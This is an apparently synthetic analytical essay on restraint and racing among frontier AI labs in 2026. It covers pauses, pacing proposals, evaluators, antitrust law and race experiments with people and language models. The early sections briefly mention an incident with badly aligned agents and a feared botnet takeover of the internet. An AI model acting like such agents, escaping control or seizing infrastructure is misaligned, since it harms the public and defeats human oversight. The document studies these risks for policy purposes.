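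The closest any rival came to matching OpenAI's pause was in October, when Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed its next big training run. Anthropic said it needed to protect the model's weights better against theft. But a developer loses less ground by delaying when a main rival has recently stopped too, so OpenAI's pause may have made Anthropic's decision easier.

OpenAI says it paused "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The pause may also have been in its own interest, because another incident soon after the first would have driven away customers and invited regulation. A company that pauses for such reasons is adjusting parametrically.

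### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a broader request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He took up the idea of pacing, which the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had promoted in July. Pacing means developing capabilities more slowly than companies could, so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet.

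He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. In his view, current models are worth studying, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By this argument, the value of a pause depends on when it happens and what researchers do with it, so a company that stops training without expanding its safety team gets much less from the pause.

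The plan had three steps. The first was for Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators, the second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the third was to negotiate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Embedded evaluators are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee, who check whether the company follows its own safety rules. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad.

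Infobae objected that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. Evaluators don't lengthen a training schedule. But Infobae underrated how much they could help later agreements, since no company will slow down in return for a promise it can't check.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He was not purely reacting to Amodei, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying he had discussed pacing at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

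ETV Bharat reported in mid-September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's delay of its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position amounts to arguing that each company should hold back when it has concerns about its own model, without a common pace for the industry.

Governments were less receptive to the proposal than most of the companies. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei had given the newspaper some reason for suspicion, since he wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States tightened chip export controls.

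OpenAI matched the evaluator pledge quickly, but neither company seems to have kept it in full. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's December commentary, calls the pledge an excellent commitment that has not been fully carried out in practice. The companies are letting evaluators in, but full access is expensive and would expose intellectual property. Amodei says only that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

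Anthropic made this pledge partly to change what others did, so it was not adjusting parametrically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) describes one way to put pressure on rivals. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This should work better for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily adopt, such as admitting evaluators, than for a training delay, which could make a rival lose its lead.

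Amodei admits that the method works better for a company at the front, but that such a company also speeds up the field. The commentary on thezvi's blog argues more harshly that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better standards.

### The White House Accord and antitrust law

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Press reports describe it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is the clearest case of negotiation in 2026, because the companies accepted a common text. But none of these measures limits how fast a company may train models, so Meta could sign two weeks after its chief executive argued against a general slowdown.

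A private agreement between labs to slow down would be legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two labs agreed to train more slowly or launch later, customers would get fewer or weaker products, and a court might treat the deal like a cartel's agreement to limit output. Anyone harmed could sue for three times their losses.

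A safety motive may be a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned competitive bidding because it believed price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. A court would give the same answer to a lab that argued competition makes AI unsafe.

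A company may still legally slow down by itself, even after seeing a rival do so. American law therefore tolerates parametric adjustment but discourages negotiation, which companies in a prisoner's dilemma need. Courts are usually more lenient towards shared technical standards than towards agreed limits on output, and companies may lobby together for a law that would restrict all of them. This helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI addressed their proposals to the public and the government.

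Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The usual suggestion is an antitrust exemption, which Senators Banks and Schiff have proposed in a bill. An exemption would need narrow limits, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to train could easily go on to discuss prices. OpenAI did not mention an exemption when it called for shared standards on 30 November.

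### The exchange of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

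Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also began requiring highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These moves are better evidence of restraint than the pretraining delay alone, because a company seeking only publicity could have postponed the run without reassigning anyone.

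Smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models until it could better detect misuse, and restricted internal use of another. But Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

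Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. On Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, well within the uncertainty around a single model's score. Outsiders therefore could not detect the delay from benchmark results, even if it changed which lab came first. Six weeks is about a fifth of American models' average seven-month lead over Chinese models.

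Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work once it has found it safe to use internally. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days, and to let a regulator extend that period. Researchers would then have time to study a new model before developers use it to help build the next one.

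The amount of progress lost by waiting depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If it would let researchers work 1.2 times as fast as the old one, they would lose only about 2.3 days of progress by using the old model for another 14 days, and 15 days by using it for another 90. If the new model would make them three times as fast, the same waits would lose them about 9 and 60 days. If a model could build a better successor in one week with no human help, a 14-day wait would stretch each generation from one week to three. The rule therefore delays progress only slightly while AI is a modest help, but much more when self-improvement becomes rapid, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow down.

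The waiting period was one of Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks when they started training a new frontier model, when they started using it internally, and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Authorities could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards did not match its capabilities. Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules.

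Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first concerns rivals, so thezvi asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. If not, even a perfectly enforced agreement with China would not change his answer, and competition explains less of Anthropic's refusal to stop than it first appears to.

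A few hours later, OpenAI published two principles of its own: an evolving limit on how far AI may get ahead of people, and proof of adequate safeguards at each new capability threshold. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning how well people can track what a model is doing. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position" for him, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

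OpenAI was probably less reactive than the gap of a few hours suggests. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described its safety controls for training and deployment on 18 November, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common capability thresholds on 22 November. OpenAI's statement also fell on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on capability growth in *Governance of superintelligence*. OpenAI may have brought its statement forward by hours or days, but it had clearly been working on the content.

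### A speed limit and a ceiling

Anthropic's waiting period and OpenAI's limit on intelligence would affect the race differently. If one company is four months ahead and every company must wait 90 days before a new model may help with research, the leader keeps roughly the same lead. If every company must instead stop at the same level of capability, the leader gets there first and loses its lead over the next four months as the others catch up.

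In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading developer is under the most pressure to cut its precautions when its rivals have caught up. A ceiling could therefore make the race more dangerous when it was raised. OpenAI's second principle would offset this by requiring each company to prove that its safeguards were adequate before going on. If regulators applied only the ceiling, the companies would resume the race level with one another.

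A ceiling also needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. InfoQ gives the logarithm of the score as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with later models below 0.8. Pachocki reported that a model at about 0.76 had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. He proposed that companies jointly promise not to go below a chosen value until they met agreed milestones in monitoring and safety.

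A model's perplexity score depends on the text it has to predict, so companies would first have to agree on a common sample and keep it out of their training data. Pachocki presents perplexity mainly as a measure of progress in pretraining. A company could stay at the permitted score and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at long tasks, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations as well.

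OpenAI has begun to publish its perplexity scores even though they are commercially sensitive. This gives rivals a reason to do the same, and shared figures would make an agreement easier to check. But developers would also see how close the race is, and Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing this can make racers less careful.

### Pauses that rivals cannot see

A company can't match a delay it doesn't know about or doesn't believe. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough and, under the 14-day rule, what counts as safety research rather than capability research.

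The best public evidence for the delay is Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its sale of shares, filed on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus already said that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights against theft, and listed this among the risks to investors. Because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic postponed something.

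The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a step he hoped would be useful to others. So the decision probably began as parametric adjustment, with the company judging that it could not yet protect the next model, and became an attempt to induce a response when Amodei publicised it.

The New Indian Express compares the problem to arms control. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. Amodei's September essay had compared a speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators are the obvious substitute for satellites, which makes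 the reported gaps in their access more serious.

OpenAI has the same difficulty. It says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A company in that position has to guess what its rivals are doing, as OpenAI apparently did before launching ChatGPT.

### Who followed whom

The table lists the main acts of restraint and what followed each one. The last column classifies each act by its apparent purpose, which is partly guesswork.

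| Act | Cost | What rivals did next | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June** | Much of a lead of several months | OpenAI and Google limited access to later models, probably for other reasons | Months | Parametric reaction |
| **Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses some training environments, July and August** | Several weeks of some work | OpenAI paused some training after its own incident | Weeks | Parametric reaction |
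| **Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, 12 September** | Exposure of secrets, but no lost training time | OpenAI made the same promise | Two days at most | Attempt to induce a response |
| **OpenAI pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, August and September** | "Real competitive cost", with no figure | Anthropic and Google went on releasing models; Anthropic later delayed a training run | About a month for the training delay | Parametric reaction |
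| **Six companies sign the White House Accord, 29 September** | Audits and internal controls | The rivals signed together | None | Negotiation |
| **Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September** | Some early users | Anthropic launched two models in November | No clear match | Parametric reaction |
| **Anthropic delays pretraining and tests a 14-day wait, 30 November** | At least six weeks on one large run | OpenAI proposed common limits but announced no new delay | Hours | Parametric at first, then an attempt to induce a response |
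| **OpenAI proposes two principles, 30 November** | Disclosure of sensitive scores | Anthropic had published its own proposals earlier that day | None | Attempt to induce a response, with a view to negotiation |

Rivals matched restraint most quickly when doing so took no time away from training. This could mean that companies respond to each other only when they give up little by doing so. The pattern could also arise because a promise is public within minutes, while a company may slow down for months without telling anyone. Anthropic's delay first became public in a prospectus, and a rival that had postponed a run in September might not yet have had any reason to disclose it.

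### Does restraint protect the leaders?

Trump asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express replies by citing George Stigler, an economist who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge in November. He said that rules designed for labs with large legal teams would let those labs do the drafting and shut out everyone else, and that Amodei had not addressed how to control the regulators.

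The labs reply that restraint costs them money and that the rules would fall mainly on them. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Neither Amodei's essay nor OpenAI's statement gives an amount, so outsiders can't weigh the sacrifice against what the companies might gain from regulation.

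The timing of Amodei's second essay adds to the suspicion. When he published it, Anthropic had been trading for eleven days, after raising about $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Its shares rose about 7 per cent that day. Tech Trenches admits that the rise proves little, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy.

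The charge is weak when it concerns unilateral restraint. If Anthropic delays training a model by six weeks and nobody else delays, every competitor benefits, including the small ones. A law, however, also binds competitors, and how much it protects the leaders depends on the provision. A $10 million audit would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20 per cent for one with $50 million. The 60 to 90 day wait would mostly affect companies whose new models advance the frontier, and would hardly affect a small company that builds on an older model.

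David Sacks, who used to handle AI policy at the White House, made the most specific accusation. Amodei had written that the regulation Anthropic supports applies only or disproportionately to frontier companies. Sacks replied that a model bill the company was circulating in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, while frontier models now take about 10²⁷. The threshold would then be 1 per cent of what frontier models use, and a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. Sacks added that the definition counts training cumulatively, so a start-up that adjusted an open model of that size might face audits, incident reports and embedded evaluators.

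If Sacks describes the draft correctly, it is much broader than the policy Amodei defends in public. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ would remove most of the objection, and Anthropic would lose nothing it says it wants.

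## How people and language models behave in simulated races (2026)

Real events rarely show whether one company changed its pace because of another, but in an experiment researchers can fix the payoffs and record every move. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which people played a two-player version of the race that Han and colleagues modelled in 2019.

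### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and paired them at random. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The two players chose at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending. Races should last nine rounds on average, and players could not know which round would be the last.

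Players earned points in each round, with a player's own points first in each cell:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earned a player 1.4 more points, whatever the rival did. This was small compared with the 100-point prize, worth £2, for the player who made the most progress. Tied players got 50 points each.

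At the end of the race, the winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60 per cent maximum would face a 40 per cent risk. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback.

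### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. They measured this attitude by asking participants to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

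The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round onward, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent treatment and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment. The gamble a participant picked did not predict how they raced.

The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later, after participants' behaviour had departed from their original model. Unsafe play was more common in this treatment, at 64.0 per cent. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that control for other factors. The researchers also recruited the groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference the lower risk caused.

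### Copying the rival's last move

When the data did not support their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. They call these analyses exploratory. Exploratory findings need more caution than registered ones, because researchers who can choose their analysis after seeing the data are more likely to find a pattern by chance.

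The clearest pattern is that people tended to copy their rivals. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607; 95 per cent confidence interval for the multiplier about 1.3 to 2.7). Someone who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time.

This figure applies to players who had just played Safe themselves and were roughly level with their rival. For players who had just played Unsafe, an interaction term adds 0.400, which raises the multiplier to 2.7. But that term has a standard error of 0.239, so the data are also compatible with no difference between the two groups.

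The type of regression the researchers preregistered gives a weaker result. It allows each pair of players its own baseline level of Unsafe play, and the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282, a multiplier of 1.3 that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Some pairs play Unsafe more than others, and without separate baselines this difference can look like a reaction to the rival. But the preregistered version may underestimate the reaction, because if two players push each other into a lasting habit, the habit becomes part of their baseline. The true effect could well lie between the two estimates.

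On these estimates, one player's Unsafe move raises the other's chance of playing Unsafe next from 50 per cent to between 57 and 73 per cent. The reaction slope is then between about 0.07 and 0.23, well below one, where the two testing labs' reactions would stop fading. The effect of a single Unsafe move would mostly disappear within two rounds. But a frontier developer has several rivals, and if it reacted this much to each of them, its response to a change they all made could be several times larger.

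A player who copies a rival may be adjusting parametrically or punishing the rival to try to change its next move. The researchers asked participants afterwards why they had chosen Safe or Unsafe and whether their opponent had affected them. The paper does not analyse the answers, and the researchers are leaving them out of the public dataset for privacy reasons, so the motive remains unknown.

In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) refitted the fullest regression and got almost the same coefficients, including 0.606 for the rival's last move. This confirms the calculation but not the finding, because the team used the same participants' data and included both original researchers. No one seems to have replicated the finding with new participants yet.

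### Does falling behind make people careless?

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for copying. In the fullest regression, the effect of a lead depends on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients gives the following multipliers for the odds of playing Unsafe when a player is one step further ahead:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Multiplier for each extra step of lead |
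|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.92 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.23 |

Players who had just played Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, while those who had just played Unsafe, the more common case, were more likely to continue if they were ahead. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the last three multipliers. The first is barely significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant when the regression leaves out how each player began (p = 0.113). A simpler regression, with one effect of position for all four cases, finds hardly any effect. The difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is better supported (p = 0.011), so position probably does matter, but the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development fits only players who had just played Safe.

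A player's position also depends partly on their earlier choices. People who often play Unsafe move faster and so are ahead more often, which could explain the bottom half of the table even if being ahead doesn't affect how they play.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that trailing players took risks because they feared falling behind. The payoffs could also explain this behavior. A player who expects to lose earns 1.4 points more per round by playing Unsafe and faces no setback, because only winners and tied players can have one. In a real race, an accident can also ruin a company in second place.

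Older contest experiments found different responses to being behind. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), pairs of players invested in research until one reached a target. Tied players invested most, followed by leaders and then followers. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), an earlier patent-race experiment, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and that the gap between players mostly did not affect investment as theory predicted.

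Followers in a patent race save money by giving up. In the AI race game, a follower who expects to lose doesn't save anything by slowing down, because going faster also earns more. A frontier developer's position has elements of both races. Skipping tests saves time and money, but catching up also requires heavy spending on computing power, so a company that falls far behind may cut corners or drop out.

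### When playing Safe pays

The participants' choices look more puzzling next to what they stood to gain. Suppose that each player has to choose either Safe or Unsafe for the whole race, which lasts nine rounds on average, and let p be the maximum risk. The expected payoffs are as follows:

- Two safe players get 59 each, which is half the prize plus one point per round.
- Two unsafe players get 68(1 − p) each, which is half the prize plus two points per round, reduced by the risk of a setback.
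- An unsafe player with a safe rival gets 121.6(1 − p), and the rival gets 5.4.

All-Safe is a Nash equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), which holds when p is at least about 0.515. All-Unsafe is a Nash equilibrium if 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, which holds when p is at most about 0.921. Between these thresholds, both are equilibria. Below them, only all-Unsafe is an equilibrium, and above them, only all-Safe is.

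In the 10 per cent treatment, even as a pair, players did better if both played Unsafe, with an expected score of 61.2 points each, compared with 59 if both played safe. Playing safe becomes better for the pair once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

The 60 and 90 per cent treatments both have two equilibria, so a player's best choice depends on what the rival will do. With a 60 per cent maximum, Safe is the better choice only if the player is at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will choose Safe, whereas 3 per cent is enough with a 90 per cent maximum. Anyone who had worked this out would almost always have chosen Safe with the 90 per cent maximum. Participants behaved the same in both treatments, so many apparently failed to recognise the better option, and even parametric adjustment requires players to recognise it.

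### Four strategies and a lot of noise

Real participants could change their minds during the race, so Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with the three strategies from 2019 (always Safe, always Unsafe, and starting Safe and then copying the rival) and a fourth, starting Unsafe and then copying the rival.

When players can use these copying strategies, always playing Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A player who starts with Unsafe and then copies a rival who always plays Safe stays half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that one Unsafe move creates a 10 per cent risk and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

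A player who starts with Safe and then copies its rival does well at high risk because it stays half a step behind an always-unsafe rival and never faces a setback. It keeps 16.6 points in a nine-round race, while playing Unsafe from the start would lead to a tie with an expected payoff of 6.8. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, starting Safe and then copying is the only equilibrium strategy. At 10 and 60 per cent, the equilibrium strategies are always playing Unsafe and copying after an Unsafe start.

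In the model, as in the 2019 one, strategies spread by imitation. According to Pham and colleagues, when players reliably imitate success, the model predicts rates of Unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 per cent as the maximum risk rises. The rates among people were 64, 56 and 56 per cent.

The researchers matched the data much more closely by making imitation very noisy. In the best-fitting version, a player who meets someone with 50 more points copies that person's strategy 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This version reproduces the higher rate of Unsafe play at 10 per cent and the small difference between the other two treatments. But players who picked among the four strategies at random would choose Unsafe half the time, so any sufficiently noisy version will come fairly close to the human average. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that people used these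 strategies.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most were small and cheap, although the paper's title calls them frontier models. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. Each model raced against a copy of itself in about 30 races. The basic prompt stated the maximum risk, the current position and the previous moves, and gave the model no personality.

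Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent, and people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models also responded differently to risk. These are the percentages of Unsafe play for people and the five models with published figures at each level, starting with those who played Unsafe most at the lowest risk:

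| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| **People (from round 2)** | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average Unsafe rate of 33 per cent implies that it rarely played Unsafe at 60 per cent risk either. At each risk level, its play was close to whichever strategy, always Safe or always Unsafe, earns two players more in total when both follow it. Playing against a copy of itself may have helped, because the two sides were likely to make the same choice.

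The models differed from people most in how little their play varied. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the opening moves of people and models into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player showed one of two and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano players showed one of three. A population of identical models could therefore race very differently from a population of people, even if both behaved the same on average.

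GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it appeared to react less to its rival's last move. That move accounted for 7 per cent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted its choices, compared with 48 per cent for people and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Even for people, the predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

The prompt could affect play more than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues also told some models what kind of executive they were playing, from very cautious to very willing to take risks, on a six-step scale. Going from the most cautious executive to the most risk-taking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own attitudes to risk had made no difference.

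It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven compared with people. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept the rules but changed the story around them, it played Unsafe between zero and about a third of the time. Larger models may do much better, but the paper reports no such test for the seven.

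### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. Neither model played Unsafe steadily more or less often as the number of companies rose. GPT-5-nano played it 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 per cent.

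Adding companies made the prize harder to win, but it also lowered the payoff from playing Safe, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of more rivals. The companies share a fixed income each round, and playing Safe reduces a company's score by one point. If every company plays Safe, each gains one point per round in a race of two, gains nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 points in a race of five.

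With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, which resembles the claimed effect of falling behind. With the two most risk-seeking personalities, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues think this may be because the leading companies had taken the lead by playing Unsafe often. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

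### From players to companies

The finding most likely to apply to companies is that people react to a rival's carelessness when they can see it, as they could after every round of the experiment. Frontier developers can see each other's launches much more easily than each other's testing, so they may copy release dates more readily than cuts in testing, and may react to false rumours about testing.

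The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. A participant could win £2 and gained less than 3p a round from playing Unsafe, so winning for its own sake may have mattered as much as the money. A company risks billions of dollars and has months to think, which should make it calculate more carefully. It also has a board that can overrule its managers, customers who may leave after an accident, and regulators who can punish it. These could weaken each company's response to a careless rival, but impatient investors could strengthen it.

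The simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes more of these pressures. Language models run six AI companies that divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. Accidents can drive customers away and bring in a regulator, and investors reward high benchmark scores. The researchers built the simulation to study how benchmark design affects the industry, so it does not test whether these pressures stop a race, but it could be adapted to do so.

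Role-playing games with informed participants give a less controlled but richer picture. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies and can negotiate, spy and make treaties. At least 39 of the games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. The companies closest to the most advanced AI tended to leave safety until the end or try to get governments to pay for it. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually defected.

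Unlike the paired participants, these teams could talk and make promises, but they still often raced. However, the three people who ran the games also designed them, decided what happened when teams acted, and drew the lessons. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Their expectations could have affected both the races and the conclusions.

In the paired experiment, the risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an accident with a frontier model could harm rivals and the public. As in the 2019 model, extending the setback to the loser might not have made players much more careful, because a safe player who is beaten by an unsafe rival has only about five points left to lose.

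## What newer models say about racing and restraint (2022 to 2026)

Newer models of the race differ in what a lab believes about its rivals. In some, each lab treats its rivals' pace as fixed and picks the pace that suits it best, which is parametric adjustment. A lab that slows down then mainly reduces its own chance of winning. In other models, each lab expects its rivals to notice what it does and respond, so the prospect of setting off a race may be enough to keep every lab slow.

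### What a month of delay costs one lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed model with fixed rivals. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between customers and capability research. It chooses the share for capability research once and keeps it throughout a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

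Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, exposed to the danger from its existing models. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period). At the racing pace in the main scenario, V is 0.083. If every lab delayed by a month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to just under 73 per cent.

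A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps its ordinary business and one also wins commercial leadership. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

Suppose three labs are level and one considers a month's delay. Waiting lowers its expected value by 0.25 per cent because later profits are worth less, and by another 2.5 per cent because its one-in-three chance at the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points. The danger also falls, but only by a third of V, because the other two labs carry on as before. The lab accepts the delay only if a third of V is at least 2.75 per cent, so V must be at least 8.3 per cent.

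With N labs, racing comes to rest where

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

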